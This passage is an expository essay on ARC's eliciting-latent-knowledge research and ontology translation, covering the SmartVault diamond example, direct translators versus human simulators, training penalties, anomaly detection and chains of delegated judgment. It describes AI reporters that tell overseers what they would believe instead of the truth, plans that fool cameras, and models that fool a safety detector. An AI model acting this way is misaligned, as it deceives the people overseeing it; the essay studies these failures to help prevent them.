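One reader of the forum version argued that once Alice and Bob agree and the conditions hold, their latents will stay linked as both learn more about the observables. This is right in the exact case, because learning only rules out possibilities, and a relation that held in all of them still holds in the rest. But the pill adds a possibility that the agreed probabilities left out. In the approximate case, the argument is less secure even for learning. Wentworth replied that he would expect the problem of the tiny mixtures to appear in updates of this kind.

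The theorem about mixtures that began with the red marker may offer a partial remedy. If a latent is natural over a mixture of several probability distributions, and remains natural when the proportions change, then it is approximately natural over each distribution separately. We could let each distribution describe the world after one of the AI's possible plans. A concept that passed this test would still translate after any plan on the list. Blood tests and walking distance would fail once the list included the pill, so we would know about the problem in advance. But somebody has to think of the pill, and Alice and Bob have to agree on what would follow from each plan. A commenter on the tiny mixtures suggested a more general approach, in which the distance between two agents' beliefs depends on what they imply about interventions as well as observations. No theorem of that kind is available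 yet.

### A function nobody has found

The theorem shows that *g* exists, but *g* may be extremely complicated. Bob's latent can be *X*₁ itself, so if *X*₁ is a film, the theorem applies even if Bob has only stored the film. The colour of the bicycle is then a function of his latent only in the sense that someone could watch the film and see it, so finding *g* means learning to recognise colours from scratch.

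To use the theorem on a network, we would also have to know which of its internal variables to treat as Λᴮ and check that they mediate. The entire internal state has the best chance of mediating, but we would then have to translate from billions of numbers. Wentworth and Lorell say their result shows that translation is possible in principle, but that the agents must still do the hard work of discovering which words refer to which latents. In the discussion of the forum version, Wentworth said that anyone trying to apply the theory directly to language models is probably deeply confused. He and Lorell want to complete a general theory of agents first.

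Training a network to produce *g*, instead of searching for it, requires a training signal based on something the developers can observe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a drone that sends the same camera and laser readings to an AI and a person. The shape of the object ahead is latent for both, though the AI may be much better at guessing it. The developers can't reward the AI for reporting the true shape, because their training objective can't depend directly on a variable that is latent for them. They can reward it only for answers that match what they can check.

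## ARC's SmartVault: training a model to report what it knows

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group led by Paul Christiano, described this training problem in 2021 under the name "eliciting latent knowledge". Latent knowledge is information that a model uses to make predictions but doesn't show in its output. In its announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, ARC described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, and said this was closely related to ontology identification.

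*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault that protects a diamond. It has so many sensors and moving parts that nobody can operate it by hand, so an AI does. The AI's predictor takes a camera's view of the room and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries them out. People watch the forecast videos and say which ones look good. Another model learns to predict their verdicts, and the AI searches for the actions whose forecast gets the best predicted verdict.

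A person can tell from a video whether the diamond is still on its pedestal without following the thousands of steps that led there. But some plans produce the same video even though the diamond is gone. The search can't distinguish these plans from good ones, because it scores only the video. Christiano and colleagues favour adding cameras but don't want to depend on them. Cameras may stop being enough as plans become more sophisticated, and it seems dangerous to have to keep adding instruments to protect the diamond from the AI that guards it.

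They would prefer to ask the predictor. If it correctly forecasts that the camera will keep showing a diamond after the real one is gone, its internal state must contain the information that explains this. So they attach a reporter, a trained component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in human terms, such as "Is the diamond in the room?" A person who got a truthful "no" could reject the plan without understanding anything else about it.

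### Two reporters with the same score

To work out what a reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show what depends on what. Both nets include the opening part of the video, the actions and the closing part, but their other variables can be completely different. The predictor starts from the opening and the actions, calculates probabilities for the values of its other variables, and uses these to forecast the closing part. The person sees the whole video and the actions, and infers the values of her own variables from them.

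Her net might have a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country". The predictor might instead have a variable for each point in space, whose value is whatever is there. Translation is easy in this case, because a program can search the points for the diamond and then look up which value of her variable covers that point.

A reporter that works like this is a direct translator. It applies the translation *f* to the predictor's internal state *z* and answers from *f*(*z*), which gives what the person should believe. A human simulator takes only the video and actions, *v*, from *z* and works out what the person would conclude from them. It answers from *s*(*v*), where *s* is her way of drawing conclusions.

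The obvious way to train a reporter is to start with easy cases. A weak AI runs the vault, and people label the videos, since they can always tell what happened. The developers hope the reporter will keep answering truthfully when a stronger AI does things that people can't follow. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, because the predictor has already worked out what is going on, and translating that may be the most natural way to answer.

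But when people can tell what happened, *f*(*z*) and *s*(*v*) give the same answer, so both reporters get a perfect score. They differ only on videos that mislead people, and people can't label those reliably. If training produces the simulator, the search will again favour any plan whose video would satisfy a person.

### What ten wrong labels do

Suppose the developers have 1,000 videos, and people have labelled each one according to whether the diamond is in the room. If every label is right, neither reporter contradicts any. Now suppose ten labels are wrong because the room was dark and people thought the pedestal was empty when it wasn't. The table shows how many labels each reporter contradicts.

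| | 1,000 correct labels | 990 correct labels and 10 wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 0 | 10 |
| Human simulator | 0 | 0 |

The simulator reproduces the ten mistakes, because the dark room misleads the simulated person too. The translator is right about all 1,000 videos but loses ten points, so training now favours the simulator. More videos of the same kind wouldn't help, because the number of mistakes would grow in proportion. Random slips, such as pressing the wrong key, make little difference because neither reporter can predict them from the video. Arbital's example of the glove and the button has the same structure.

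Christiano and colleagues suggest several remedies. Developers could penalise an answer only when a person finds it clearly worse than some alternative, so that doubtful cases don't affect the score. They could train another AI to point out how a label might be wrong, and discard the video if the person is no longer sure. They could also try to train an honest reporter on less data. If it needs 10,000 examples, an error rate well below one in 10,000 is tolerable, because the examples will probably contain no mistakes. But the method that saves data must not favour the simulator.

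By that standard, ten mistakes in 1,000 videos is far too many. Christiano and colleagues still consider wrong labels the less fundamental problem, and the table supports this view, because even perfect labels produce only a tie.

### Builder and breaker

Christiano and colleagues look for a way to break the tie by playing a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" describes a possible world where that strategy produces a bad reporter. The builder must then either argue that this world makes no sense or propose a new strategy. A single plausible failure, however unlikely, is enough to reject a strategy.

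They set this standard because a method that works on AI of human ability might fail soon afterwards, when there is no time to find another. The breaker has to show that the model understands the question, that its answer is plainly wrong about something concrete, and that it has the information to know better. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of "know". They look for informal signs, such as a feature of the model's computation that reliably tracks the fact in question and that makes its forecasts more accurate. They also restrict themselves to narrow elicitation, which means getting true answers to questions that people already understand and that have clear answers. (They hope this is enough if people leave harder judgments to their future selves.)

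Christiano and colleagues concede that real networks don't reason with tidy Bayes nets. They reply that a predictor could work this way at least some of the time, and that it would be strange for a strategy to succeed with messy predictors and fail with a tidy one. However, the Alignment Research Center acknowledges on its home page that rejecting strategies on paper may mean missing some that exploit the structure of realistic models.

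### Better-informed labels

The simulator scores as well as the translator because the labels record what people believe after watching a video. The builder's early proposals therefore try to get labels from someone who knows more.

One proposal is to have the operator who planned the actions label the result. She runs the vault and tries to mislead the colleagues who watch, but she labels truthfully. Suppose a person could think of a hundred explanations for what is happening in the vault. A colleague thinks of only three and finds no sign of them, but the operator's plan uses a different one. A reporter that simulates the colleague will now contradict some of the operator's labels.

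The breaker responds with a better simulator, which uses only human concepts and checks as many of the hundred explanations as it can. If the simulator misses what the operator did, the predictor has missed it too, so the translator does no better than the simulator in training. The simulator will still give wrong answers when a stronger AI's plan depends on physics that no human knows.

The builder next proposes expanding what humans know, which AI assistants could do by doing science and explaining the results to people. Proposals for keeping such assistants honest include debate, in which AIs argue against each other in front of a human judge, and amplification, which divides a task into parts small enough for a person to check. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these proposals work. The operator could then use the new knowledge to make plans that the old human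 net can't explain, and a reporter that relies on the old net would fail.

The breaker replies that science may be an inefficient way to acquire the predictor's knowledge. The predictor learned by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its errors, so its knowledge may not be in a form people could follow. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second model could take far more computing power to train. They want a solution that needs only slightly more computing power than an AI without safeguards. If human science, even with AI help, can't match the predictor's knowledge within that limit, a reporter that simulates the best-informed people the limit allows will still pass the training.

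The builder then proposes using the efficient method on the human net. This technique, called imitative generalization, searches for the changes to a person's net that would let her make the best predictions with the help of AI assistants. She adopts the improved net, uses it to run the vault, and labels the results. If the search works, her model of the world is as good as the predictor's.

This proposal fails if there is an ontology mismatch. Ideally, the search would add new facts to her net, such as facts about transistors, and leave "diamond" and "robber" unchanged, but the net that predicts best may contain neither concept. She could then predict every pixel of the video and still have no way to say whether the diamond is in the room. The designer of 1900 had the same problem when her physics changed.

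Christiano and colleagues don't think this makes the problem hopeless. As an analogy, they imagine aliens giving us a program that simulates our universe, along with software that turns the simulation into video. Discovering the program's rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years. With the program running in front of us, we might find the parts that correspond to people and houses in a few years, and the right match might be obvious once we saw it.

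ARC isn't satisfied with this, because it wants to describe how people would recognise the right match for any neural net and doesn't yet know how. The two identical rooms are a reason for caution, since a wrong match can fit as well as the right one.

The builder could try to avoid the mismatch by training the predictor to use human concepts from the start. This might work in practice, but it might also make the forecasts worse, and ARC's problem requires the reporter to leave their quality about the same.

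### How the two ontologies might differ

Christiano and colleagues use "ontology identification" for the case in which the predictor uses a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the person's, and the main difficulty is finding the correspondence. They describe several ways the two models could differ.

The standard example is a difference in physics. People might think in terms of solid objects and fluids while the AI models atoms, or they might use today's particle physics while the AI models vibrating strings. Christiano and colleagues find such examples useful for testing ideas but don't expect them to occur.

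An AI could also use more abstract concepts than people do. It might predict the distant future from laws about how ideas spread and societies change, without representing what any individual wants or believes. Those laws would have consequences for individuals, and the AI could probably predict what individuals would say. But if someone asked whether a particular child is happy, the AI's main calculation would not include that information.

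ARC worries most about messy mismatches, in which the AI's concepts are neither more nor less detailed versions of human ones and may not even look like concepts to us. As evidence, it cites the language models of 2021, in which researchers could recognise some, but far from all, of the internal structure. If models become harder to understand as they become more capable, it will be less and less clear whether they are describing their own internal state or just predicting what a person would say. In terms of the theorem on natural latents, a translation might exist for a messy mismatch but be far too complicated for anyone to find.

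ARC is very unsure how much of the whole problem this is, and says that ontology identification could be 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty. Training might also produce a predictor that contains learning processes or goals of its own, which ARC calls "learned optimization", and ARC has only a rough plan for dealing with that. The wide range reflects real uncertainty, since ARC can't test this plan until it understands ontology identification better. A complete solution to the vault problem might therefore leave most of the work undone.

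### Penalising the simulator

If better labels can't break the tie, the developers could try to break it by looking at how each reporter produces its answers. Training normally minimizes the number of errors a reporter makes. The developers can add a penalty and minimize

*L* + λ*C*

instead, where *L* is the number of errors, *C* is some cost of the reporter, and λ is the weight they give to that cost. With perfect labels, *L* is zero for both reporters and the cheaper one wins. With the ten wrong labels from the example above, the translator wins only if λ times its cost advantage is greater than 10. A large advantage would therefore leave room for some human error.

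A penalty on complexity ought to favour the translator, because the simulator has to contain a complete model of how a person thinks, while the translator only has to map the predictor's variables to the person's. That mapping can be very short if the developers train a separate reporter for each question.

But as the predictor grows, the code needed to simulate a person stays the same length, while the translator may keep getting longer. Suppose the simulator takes a million lines of code, and the translator takes 10,000 when the predictor models solid objects. If the translator becomes ten times longer each time the predictor moves to a finer level of description, from objects to molecules, then atoms, then fields, it reaches ten million lines, ten times the length of the simulator. Christiano and colleagues admit that an example like this isn't very realistic, and that physics has only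 so many levels, but they think other kinds of mismatch could have the same effect.

**Computation.** The developers could instead penalise the time a reporter takes to answer. The simulator has to infer everything a person would infer from the video, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. But if the predictor has 10¹³ variables, even looking things up may be slow.

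The penalty could still favor the translator, because a simulator that does its best on hard questions needs more and more time. But the training videos may not contain the right kind of hard question. An encrypted message, for example, is extremely hard for a simulated person to read, but the predictor can't read it either, so it gives the translator no advantage. The penalty works only if the dataset contains enough questions that are slow to answer by simulation and quick to answer by translation. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that someone might design such a dataset, and they considered this counterexample weaker than the earlier ones.

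The predictor computes its variables in some order, ending with the forecast video. An honest reporter shouldn't need the video to say where the diamond is. Suppose someone takes the diamond at noon, and a clue that people would notice appears on camera at one o'clock. If the predictor works forward through the day, the translator can answer as soon as the predictor reaches noon, but the simulator has to wait until the predictor reaches one to find out what people will believe. The developers could therefore penalize each reporter for its own computation plus all the computation behind the variables it reads.

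This fails when the predictor can predict what people will believe before it can predict what is true. Suppose that by eleven o'clock in the forecast, it is certain that no clue will ever appear but uncertain whether anyone will take the diamond. A reporter that says "yes" as soon as it is certain that either the diamond will stay or people will think it has stayed could answer at eleven, while the honest reporter has to continue to noon. If this shortcut ever saves computation on the training videos, the penalty favors it.

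**Dependence on one predictor.** A translator might determine whether the diamond is in the room by comparing the predictor's variables 38 and 187. If we attach it to a predictor that stores its information differently, its answers will be meaningless. The simulator uses only the video and the actions, so it works with any predictor that represents those in the same way. Christiano and colleagues consider penalizing a reporter in proportion to the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with.

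A simulator can get around this by storing a description of its intended predictor and giving nonsense answers whenever it detects a different one. This adds little complexity if the description is short. A predictor that applies a few simple laws to an enormous number of atoms has a short description but is still very hard to translate.

People could also check whether a reporter's answers are consistent across cases. Suppose two almost identical plans both lead to a theft, but the theft is visible in only one of the videos. A reporter that mentions a theft only for that plan is probably a simulator. To pass this check, a bad reporter has to give answers that look consistent as well as convincing.

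Christiano and colleagues suspect that this is always possible, since otherwise the consistency checks would determine the truth by themselves. They also suspect that it can take little computation, because looking consistent to people depends mostly on how people think. They consider this argument far from conclusive and think it quite possible that some check would give the translator a large advantage.

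All these counterexamples rely on a predictor so large that translating it takes more computation than simulating a person, so they are less worrying for small systems. They are still relevant to today's language models, which have already learned to predict what people write. A reporter attached to such a model could use what the model has learned about human beliefs, and simulating a person might then take almost no extra computation.

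Christiano and colleagues first thought the hard part was finding any training objective that favors the translator. After working through the penalties, they were no longer sure that the problem had a fundamental difficulty rather than many technical ones. Christiano put the chance that the worst case has a solution at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

### Shared concepts

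ARC's version of the problem lets the breaker make the predictor as alien as they like, but it also assumes that the predictor knows about the diamond. These assumptions are in tension. The clearest evidence that the predictor knows would be a feature of its computation that reliably tracks the diamond and improves its forecasts, but a predictor with such a feature already has something close to the human concept. If the predictor had no such feature, the direct translator would have nothing to translate and would have to work out what happened from scratch.

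The assumption is reasonable for diamonds, but much less so for consent or depression. A diamond is solid, stays where people put it, and normally looks like the same object from every side of the room, so "the diamond is in the room" is close to redundant in Wentworth and Lorell's sense.

A person and an AI may track the same object in different ways. For example, two passengers may follow a ferry, one by its radio signal and the other by its timetable. They will agree on most days, but not when the ferry breaks down. Similarly, if the predictor tracks the diamond by one regularity and people track it by another, a translation that fits every training video could fail in the unusual cases that people wanted a reporter for.

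### Might the translator come by default?

A more optimistic objection is that ordinary training will produce the direct translator. Theorems show that no learning method does well on every possible problem, yet machine learning works because the problems people give it have a lot of structure. Similarly, the human simulator might be possible in theory but rare in practice. Christiano and colleagues think many people who are optimistic about alignment implicitly believe this, or believe that developers can get by with weaker AIs until those AIs help solve the problem.

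The Alignment Research Center (ARC) accepts a version of the objection for small cases. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (eliciting latent knowledge), which describes work from 2022, proposes several toy versions of the vault. In one, a robot pushes rocks and a diamond around a grid, and a model learns to predict the readings of two cameras and a scale. ARC sees very little reason to expect a human simulator to be easier to learn than a direct translator in such cases, and expects that simply training a model to tell good outcomes from bad ones would work.

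It is hard to know how far this extends. Translation is easy in a toy predictor because the predictor is small. Training on human writing could make simulation easy for a language model, but it could also give the model human concepts and so make translation easy too. We can't tell by argument alone which effect is stronger, and researchers have since run experiments on real models that they trained to answer wrongly.

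### ARC's work after the report

The 2022 post also describes a plan that tries to avoid the need for a translation. The developers collect videos in which the diamond appears to stay, and does stay, in the vault. They look for an explanation of why the predictor's network forecasts such videos. A steady image of the same diamond from several angles is a specific pattern of millions of pixels, so something in the network must account for it. If the predictor models atoms, the explanation may be that light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of them.

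When the AI proposes a new plan, the developers ask whether the diamond appears in the forecast for this normal reason. If the explanation no longer applies, they reject the plan, even if they don't know what the new reason is. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. It needs trustworthy examples of normal videos, but nobody has to find the predictor's variable for "diamond".

This works for the diamond because a diamond normally appears on camera only if it is there. But the river below the coatings factory looks clear because nothing in the water blocks or colours the light, and that remains the reason after the factory adds a colourless solvent. A test of why the river looks clear would therefore find nothing unusual. The developers would have to choose a different observation that the solvent does affect, which they could do only if they already suspected something like the solvent.

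ARC had no adequate definition of "explanation" when it wrote the post. It also thought there was a good chance that explanations for a real network's behaviour would be impossible to find, by this plan or any other.

By 2025, ARC had moved on from eliciting latent knowledge, according to *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account. The visitor had found that work sensible as philosophy but hard to turn into experiments on current models. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes the new goal, which is to estimate a network's behavior more accurately than anyone could by running it on random inputs.

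Suppose a detector marks each of a model's outputs as catastrophic or not, and a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The probability of catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, and we would need around 10¹⁸ random inputs to estimate it by counting. Someone who knew about the three events could estimate each one separately, with about three million inputs in total, and multiply the results. ARC hopes to extract this kind of structure from networks automatically. Its "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that, for any type of network, given a suitable explanation of the network, a method that reasons from structure can do at least as well as random sampling in the same computing time.

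ARC doesn't expect people to understand these explanations, which may be as large and obscure as the network itself. So only the detector, *C*, still needs a translation into human concepts. ARC notes that a model smarter than *C* could fool it, but leaves this problem mostly outside the post's scope. This is the central problem for an outcome definition of alignment, because *C* is used to judge the outcomes.

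*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 overview by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, describes mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan that is "mostly on the back burner". Nobody has stated it as a precise mathematical conjecture. The plan also needs a function to rate how good an output or a state of the world is. The researcher considers this the most neglected part of the agenda, and sees a real technical problem in distinguishing a good world from one the user merely thinks is good.

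Christiano announced in *returning to arc* (2026) that he had come back as executive director. He thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding them is practical. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals at about 10%. He still believes that explanations could help developers write training objectives that refer to the causes of what people observe, which is what a reporter for the vault would need. ARC hasn't worked on this much recently, because he expects the main bottleneck to be finding explanations at all.

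## Delegated judgment: translating plain facts and deferring values

Even if ARC's problem were solved and a reporter always told the truth about the diamond, that would not help answer the question "Is this a good future?" To judge a plan's consequences over a century, a person would have to understand events and ideas that nobody has words for yet, and even then she might not know what she thinks of them. Christiano and colleagues give the example of deciding whether an alien form of life matters morally, which may require concepts that people don't have.

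In the appendices of their 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues suggest a way around this. The AI translates only plain facts about what happens to particular people. People use those facts to choose whom to trust with the next decision, those people choose in turn, and the last of them judges the far future. The translation *f* then has to cover only plain facts, because the verdict *V* comes from someone who has had much longer to think. Christiano and colleagues see a good chance that answers to plain questions would be enough to deploy powerful AI safely, though they offer the procedure as an illustration, not a finished design.

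### What counts as a plain question

ARC restricts itself to narrow elicitation, which leaves out new concepts and disputes over definitions. If something important happens that people have no way to ask about, the AI may attribute it to chance.

Christiano and colleagues argue that this omission is less dangerous than it sounds, because a future that is going well shouldn't produce many hard cases. If it is unclear whether somebody is alive or healthy, something has already gone wrong, and a cautious person can reject the plan without settling the question.

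They most want to know why people look safe. In the normal story, the AI meets people's needs, they go on living, and a working camera records them. But the camera could be facing a moving picture, machines built to look human, or actors who have learned to seem happy. The people could also be the original ones, with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons. In each of these stories, the scene looks normal only because somebody worked to make it so. A moving picture could show anything, for example, so it will show a family eating breakfast only if someone designs it to. The AI doesn't have to explain how the trick works, as long as it doesn't say that the normal story is true.

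In one of several borderline cases that Christiano and colleagues discuss, an AI models the world as constantly changing fields, and a man asks it whether this is the chair he was sitting on a minute ago. The AI should say yes, even if it has no concept of a lasting object, because "it's the same chair" is how he explains why the chair looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05. If someone has secretly swapped the chair for an identical one, it would be wrong to tell him that the chair has been there all along. The same goes if someone replaced the chair piece by piece during that minute. Philosophers could argue over whether it is still the same chair, but the man would clearly be wrong to think it looks the same because nothing happened to it.

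In another case, an AI knows that viruses cause flu, but the people asking it questions think that miasma, or bad air, does. Ten people fall ill after a party. If a virus spread among them, the AI ought to say that miasma was present, because "miasma" is the askers' word for the real thing that makes people fall ill together in this way. If someone poisoned them, the AI ought to say there was no miasma, even though the askers would have guessed there was. Christiano and colleagues don't insist on these answers, because the theory of miasma is so poor that they would treat any failure here as a problem for philosophy rather than machine learning.

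A strawberry that an AI has assembled from scratch is hard to classify, because nobody has settled which arrangements of atoms count as strawberries. One suggestion is to ask where it came from. An ordinary strawberry grew on a plant, which grew from the seed of an earlier strawberry, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual. The assembled one has no such history, and a person who wants an ordinary strawberry can reject it for that reason.

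The same approach separates two cases of tampering with a man's brain. Suppose a tiny machine nudges one of his neurons and he picks 7 when asked for a random number. "Chance" is still an acceptable explanation, because people know just as little about the chemistry that normally decides such choices. But if a machine has replaced the part of his brain that recalls facts, and he says that Paris is the capital of France, it would be plainly wrong to explain this by saying he learned it at school.

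Asking for a thing's history avoids many arguments about words, and it would have helped the designer who wanted ordinary diamonds. It helps less with "happy", which Christiano and colleagues list alongside "alive" and "healthy". People can tell a happy woman from an actress by asking why she smiles. But happiness is more like miasma than like a chair, in that people who knew a woman's whole history could still disagree about whether she is happy after getting used to a bad marriage.

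### From tomorrow's self to the last delegate

Suppose a woman's AI is deciding whether to lock her door tonight. In a simple world without chance, the procedure would work as follows.

1. The AI considers its possible actions and predicts the world that each would lead to. These worlds contain people she might trust to judge on her behalf, usually herself tomorrow.
2. She asks plain questions about these people and picks the one she would most like to decide for her, *H*₁. If one version of her missed a meal and the other ate, she will probably pick the one who ate. She doesn't try to work out the long-run effects of her choice.
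3. The AI predicts whom *H*₁ would pick from the same worlds, if *H*₁ could ask the same kind of questions. This person is *H*₂.
4. The AI repeats this for *H*₃, *H*₄ and so on, for a long time.
5. It then takes the action that it predicts the last delegate would like best.

She doesn't have to choose herself as her delegate. She might prefer somebody wiser, or need to pick someone else because she is about to die. She could also have two AIs debate which candidate deserves her trust and settle their factual disputes by questioning the predictor. In a fuller version, each delegate would also say how much they like what is happening in each world, instead of leaving every such judgment to the end.

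The early delegates know little more than she does, but the later ones have had time to learn, so they can have opinions about things she couldn't describe. Her preferences about the far future are, in effect, whatever these delegates conclude.

The real world involves chance, so she would be choosing between probability distributions over delegates. Someone would then have to decide how to combine the verdicts of the possible delegates. Christiano and colleagues think this is solvable. They are less sure that an AI can answer the questions the procedure requires, such as what she would say next week if the AI did one thing now and another thing later. They think an AI may be able to, because any AI that plans far ahead has to consider such cases, at least implicitly.

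The report also states several assumptions. It must be fairly easy to keep people safe and reasonably happy while the AI carries out complicated plans to gain influence on their behalf. People must be content for AI to do only the basics for now and leave later generations to decide what is good. The AI's reasoning about what people want must be at least as good as the report's, and the people taking part must be basically reasonable.

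The AI only has to keep people safe and collect resources useful for many purposes, then hand over control when they have decided what they want. It doesn't need to know what they will want in 500 years. Christiano and colleagues argue that a hostile AI would have to solve similar problems, because it would be gathering resources for future copies of itself. The only other things the helpful AI needs to know are what "safe" means to the people it serves and how they want to change.

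But a helpful AI and a hostile one could look much alike for years, since both would be acquiring money and influence. The people relying on the helpful one would have little evidence that it was helpful besides its answers to their questions. If its reporter were a human simulator, they would choose whichever delegates looked safe on camera.

The delegates' concepts will also change. The woman asks about meals and locked doors, but her fiftieth delegate may ask about things nobody today has heard of, and the AI has to answer in that delegate's terms. No one alive today can label examples of those things. Whether a question is plain depends on who is asking it, so the AI needs a new translation whenever the delegates' way of thinking changes.

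### Two earlier proposals

The idea of deferring to wiser people predates ARC. In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition as a goal for a very powerful AI. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, and were more like the people they wish they were. It would then act on those wishes where they agree.

Such an AI would not need a written list of human values, but much would remain to translate. The AI would have to find the people in its model of the world and identify what they want. It would also have to distinguish changes that improve a person's thinking from changes that damage it, because the condition "if we knew more" depends on that distinction. If someone's values change after she reads a thousand books, we might say she has learned something, but if a fever changes them, we would say she has been ill.

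The general name for this approach is indirect normativity, a term introduced by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It means specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions (forum entry, *Indirect normativity*). *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) offers what Christiano believed was the first precise goal to be "not terrible", meaning that an AI could pursue it without restrictions and without obviously terrible consequences. He didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

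Even a precisely defined goal requires translation. The definition has to pick out the person whose judgment counts, and if she is judging the actual world, someone has to describe that world to her in terms she can use.

The 2021 procedure reduces the gap at each step. It moves from a person to herself tomorrow, rather than directly to what she would think under ideal conditions, and she can compare the candidates using words she already has. Nobody has to define "knew more", because the delegates learn during their predicted lives.

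One commenter preferred Christiano's 2012 goal to a later design for an ethical AI because it assumes less about the nature of morality. The commenter also doubted that people's most basic norms determine their moral views, which seem to depend heavily on their surroundings and how people there compete for status. If so, two chains of delegates that start from the same woman could reach different conclusions, even if every choice along the way was reasonable.

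### What small errors add up to

A chain of delegates can also go wrong by accident. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this but don't give an error rate. For illustration, suppose that each day brings an independent 0.1% chance of a bad choice that nobody undoes. The chance of avoiding any such choice for *n* days is then 0.999ⁿ.

| Length of chain | Chance that it is intact |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 97% |
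| 1 year | 69% |
| 10 years | 2.6% |

For an even chance of lasting a century, the daily risk would have to be no more than about one in 53,000.

Christiano and colleagues reply that ordinary life has always run this risk. A student who decides which friends to spend the evening with is also slightly shaping who she will be tomorrow. Her hope of becoming wise depends on a long series of such choices, each made by the person she became through the previous one. They compare this to a "bucket brigade", a line of people passing buckets of water to a fire. The procedure still allows people to grow slowly and carefully if they want to. They think that if our descendants can't work out what is good, even with all the tools they will be able to build, there was probably never much hope of anyone doing it.

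The table is also too pessimistic in one way, because people do recover from bad choices. Someone who joins a cult may leave it. If a chain that has gone wrong has a 1% chance each day of getting back on course, then in the long run it will be on course about 91% of the time:

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.001) ≈ 0.91.

This works only if the delegates still want to get back. A delegate whose idea of a trustworthy person has changed may keep choosing people like himself.

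The number of candidates weakens the comparison with ordinary life. The student chooses among a few possible evenings, but the AI may consider thousands of possible worlds, each containing a version of her, and pick the one she would like best. If one version in 1,000 has changed in a harmful way that also makes her seem especially trustworthy, the chance that a set of 1,000 includes at least one such version is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If there is one, the procedure would pick her. So a flaw that affects one candidate in 1,000 could spoil most of the choices. Christiano and colleagues mention that the favourite might be unusually likely to choose badly, and suggest delegating to a mixture of people in such cases. That would help, but it also gives up some of the benefit of picking a favourite.

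### An advertisement for paperclips

Someone can also cause bad choices deliberately. Suppose a brilliant marketer who cares only about paperclips shows a man a ten-second advertisement. Five years later, after much thought, the man decides to devote his life to making paperclips. Nothing in those five years looks wrong to him, so he has no reason to object, and the last delegate will approve of the paperclips.

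Plain questions won't reveal this influence. The man doesn't understand how advertisements affect his values, so the AI may treat their effect as chance, just as it may with the tiny machine and the random number. The man can't tell a clever plan from noise if he can't follow why it works. Christiano and colleagues could ask for a more ambitious reporter that warns people about influences they wouldn't approve of, but they doubt the methods in their report could produce one.

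They rely instead on the fact that successful manipulation is rare unless somebody arranges it. Before the man sees any advertisement, he doesn't care which of many he is shown. The AI can predict what he would conclude after each one. If almost all of these future selves think filling the world with paperclips is a bad idea, and only the one who saw the marketer's advertisement likes it, the AI can follow the majority. It doesn't need to know how the advertisement works or whether it was manipulation.

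This might even help with the nameless effect in the river example, where a chemical slowly changes how the people of a valley live with each other. Suppose the factory could use a hundred production processes that look equally good to the judge, and only one has this effect. The people who would live in the valley under the other 99 processes could then outvote the people the chemical had changed, without anyone needing a word for the change. But if every cheap process had the same effect, the majority would have changed too, and the vote would not detect it.

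The method has trouble with rare conditions that people need. Christiano and colleagues imagine that people slowly go mad in most mixtures of gases and stay sane only in ordinary air. If the AI considers many different atmospheres, most of its predicted people will go mad, and it might conclude that careful thought leads to madness. They would therefore let other arguments override the majority, such as the argument that one set of conditions most resembles those in which humans have always lived. They don't want to favour whatever would have happened by default, since a manipulator may already have arranged it.

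Another difficulty is that the AI has to consider what the marketer might have done differently. It can easily compare its own possible actions because it already predicts the consequences of each one, but it may know only that an opponent exists and is clever. Christiano and colleagues think this problem could remain open even if narrow elicitation worked perfectly.

The AI might also find it easier to make people satisfied than to serve them well. One proposed safeguard is to have people in one possible future judge another, with the AI's help, so that the AI gains nothing by manipulating the people in the future being judged. This works only if the judges are themselves safe from manipulation. The judges may also have different preferences from the people whose lives they are judging.

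### Can plain facts do without values?

The procedure needs facts that the AI can report without already knowing what people value. A 2022 forum post on automated ontology identification, written in reply to ARC's request for feedback, argues that such facts may not be cleanly separable from values.

The post considers a method that takes a predictor and a set of cases people can label perfectly, the easy set *E*₀, and produces a reporter that answers yes or no. The reporter must never say yes when the truth is no, and it must say yes in at least one case outside *E*₀. Since its yes is always right, the developers can add the new case to the easy set and run the method again on the larger set *E*₁. Each round adds at least one case. If they can always find a suitable predictor for the next round, the process can stop only when the easy set includes every case. The post doesn't prove that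 the process would reach that point, and it doesn't claim a formal proof that the method is impossible.

Such a reporter would seem to need too much information, because people have to adjust their concepts in strange enough cases, and they do so according to what they want. In the post's example, the organisers of a paragliding event distinguished licensed pilots from unlicensed ones, and then a very experienced pilot arrived from abroad without a local licence. The organisers could have classified this pilot in several sensible ways, and they chose one that suited their purposes. A reporter that extended "licensed" correctly to every possible pilot would need information about those purposes, even though its training examples were only about who had a licence.

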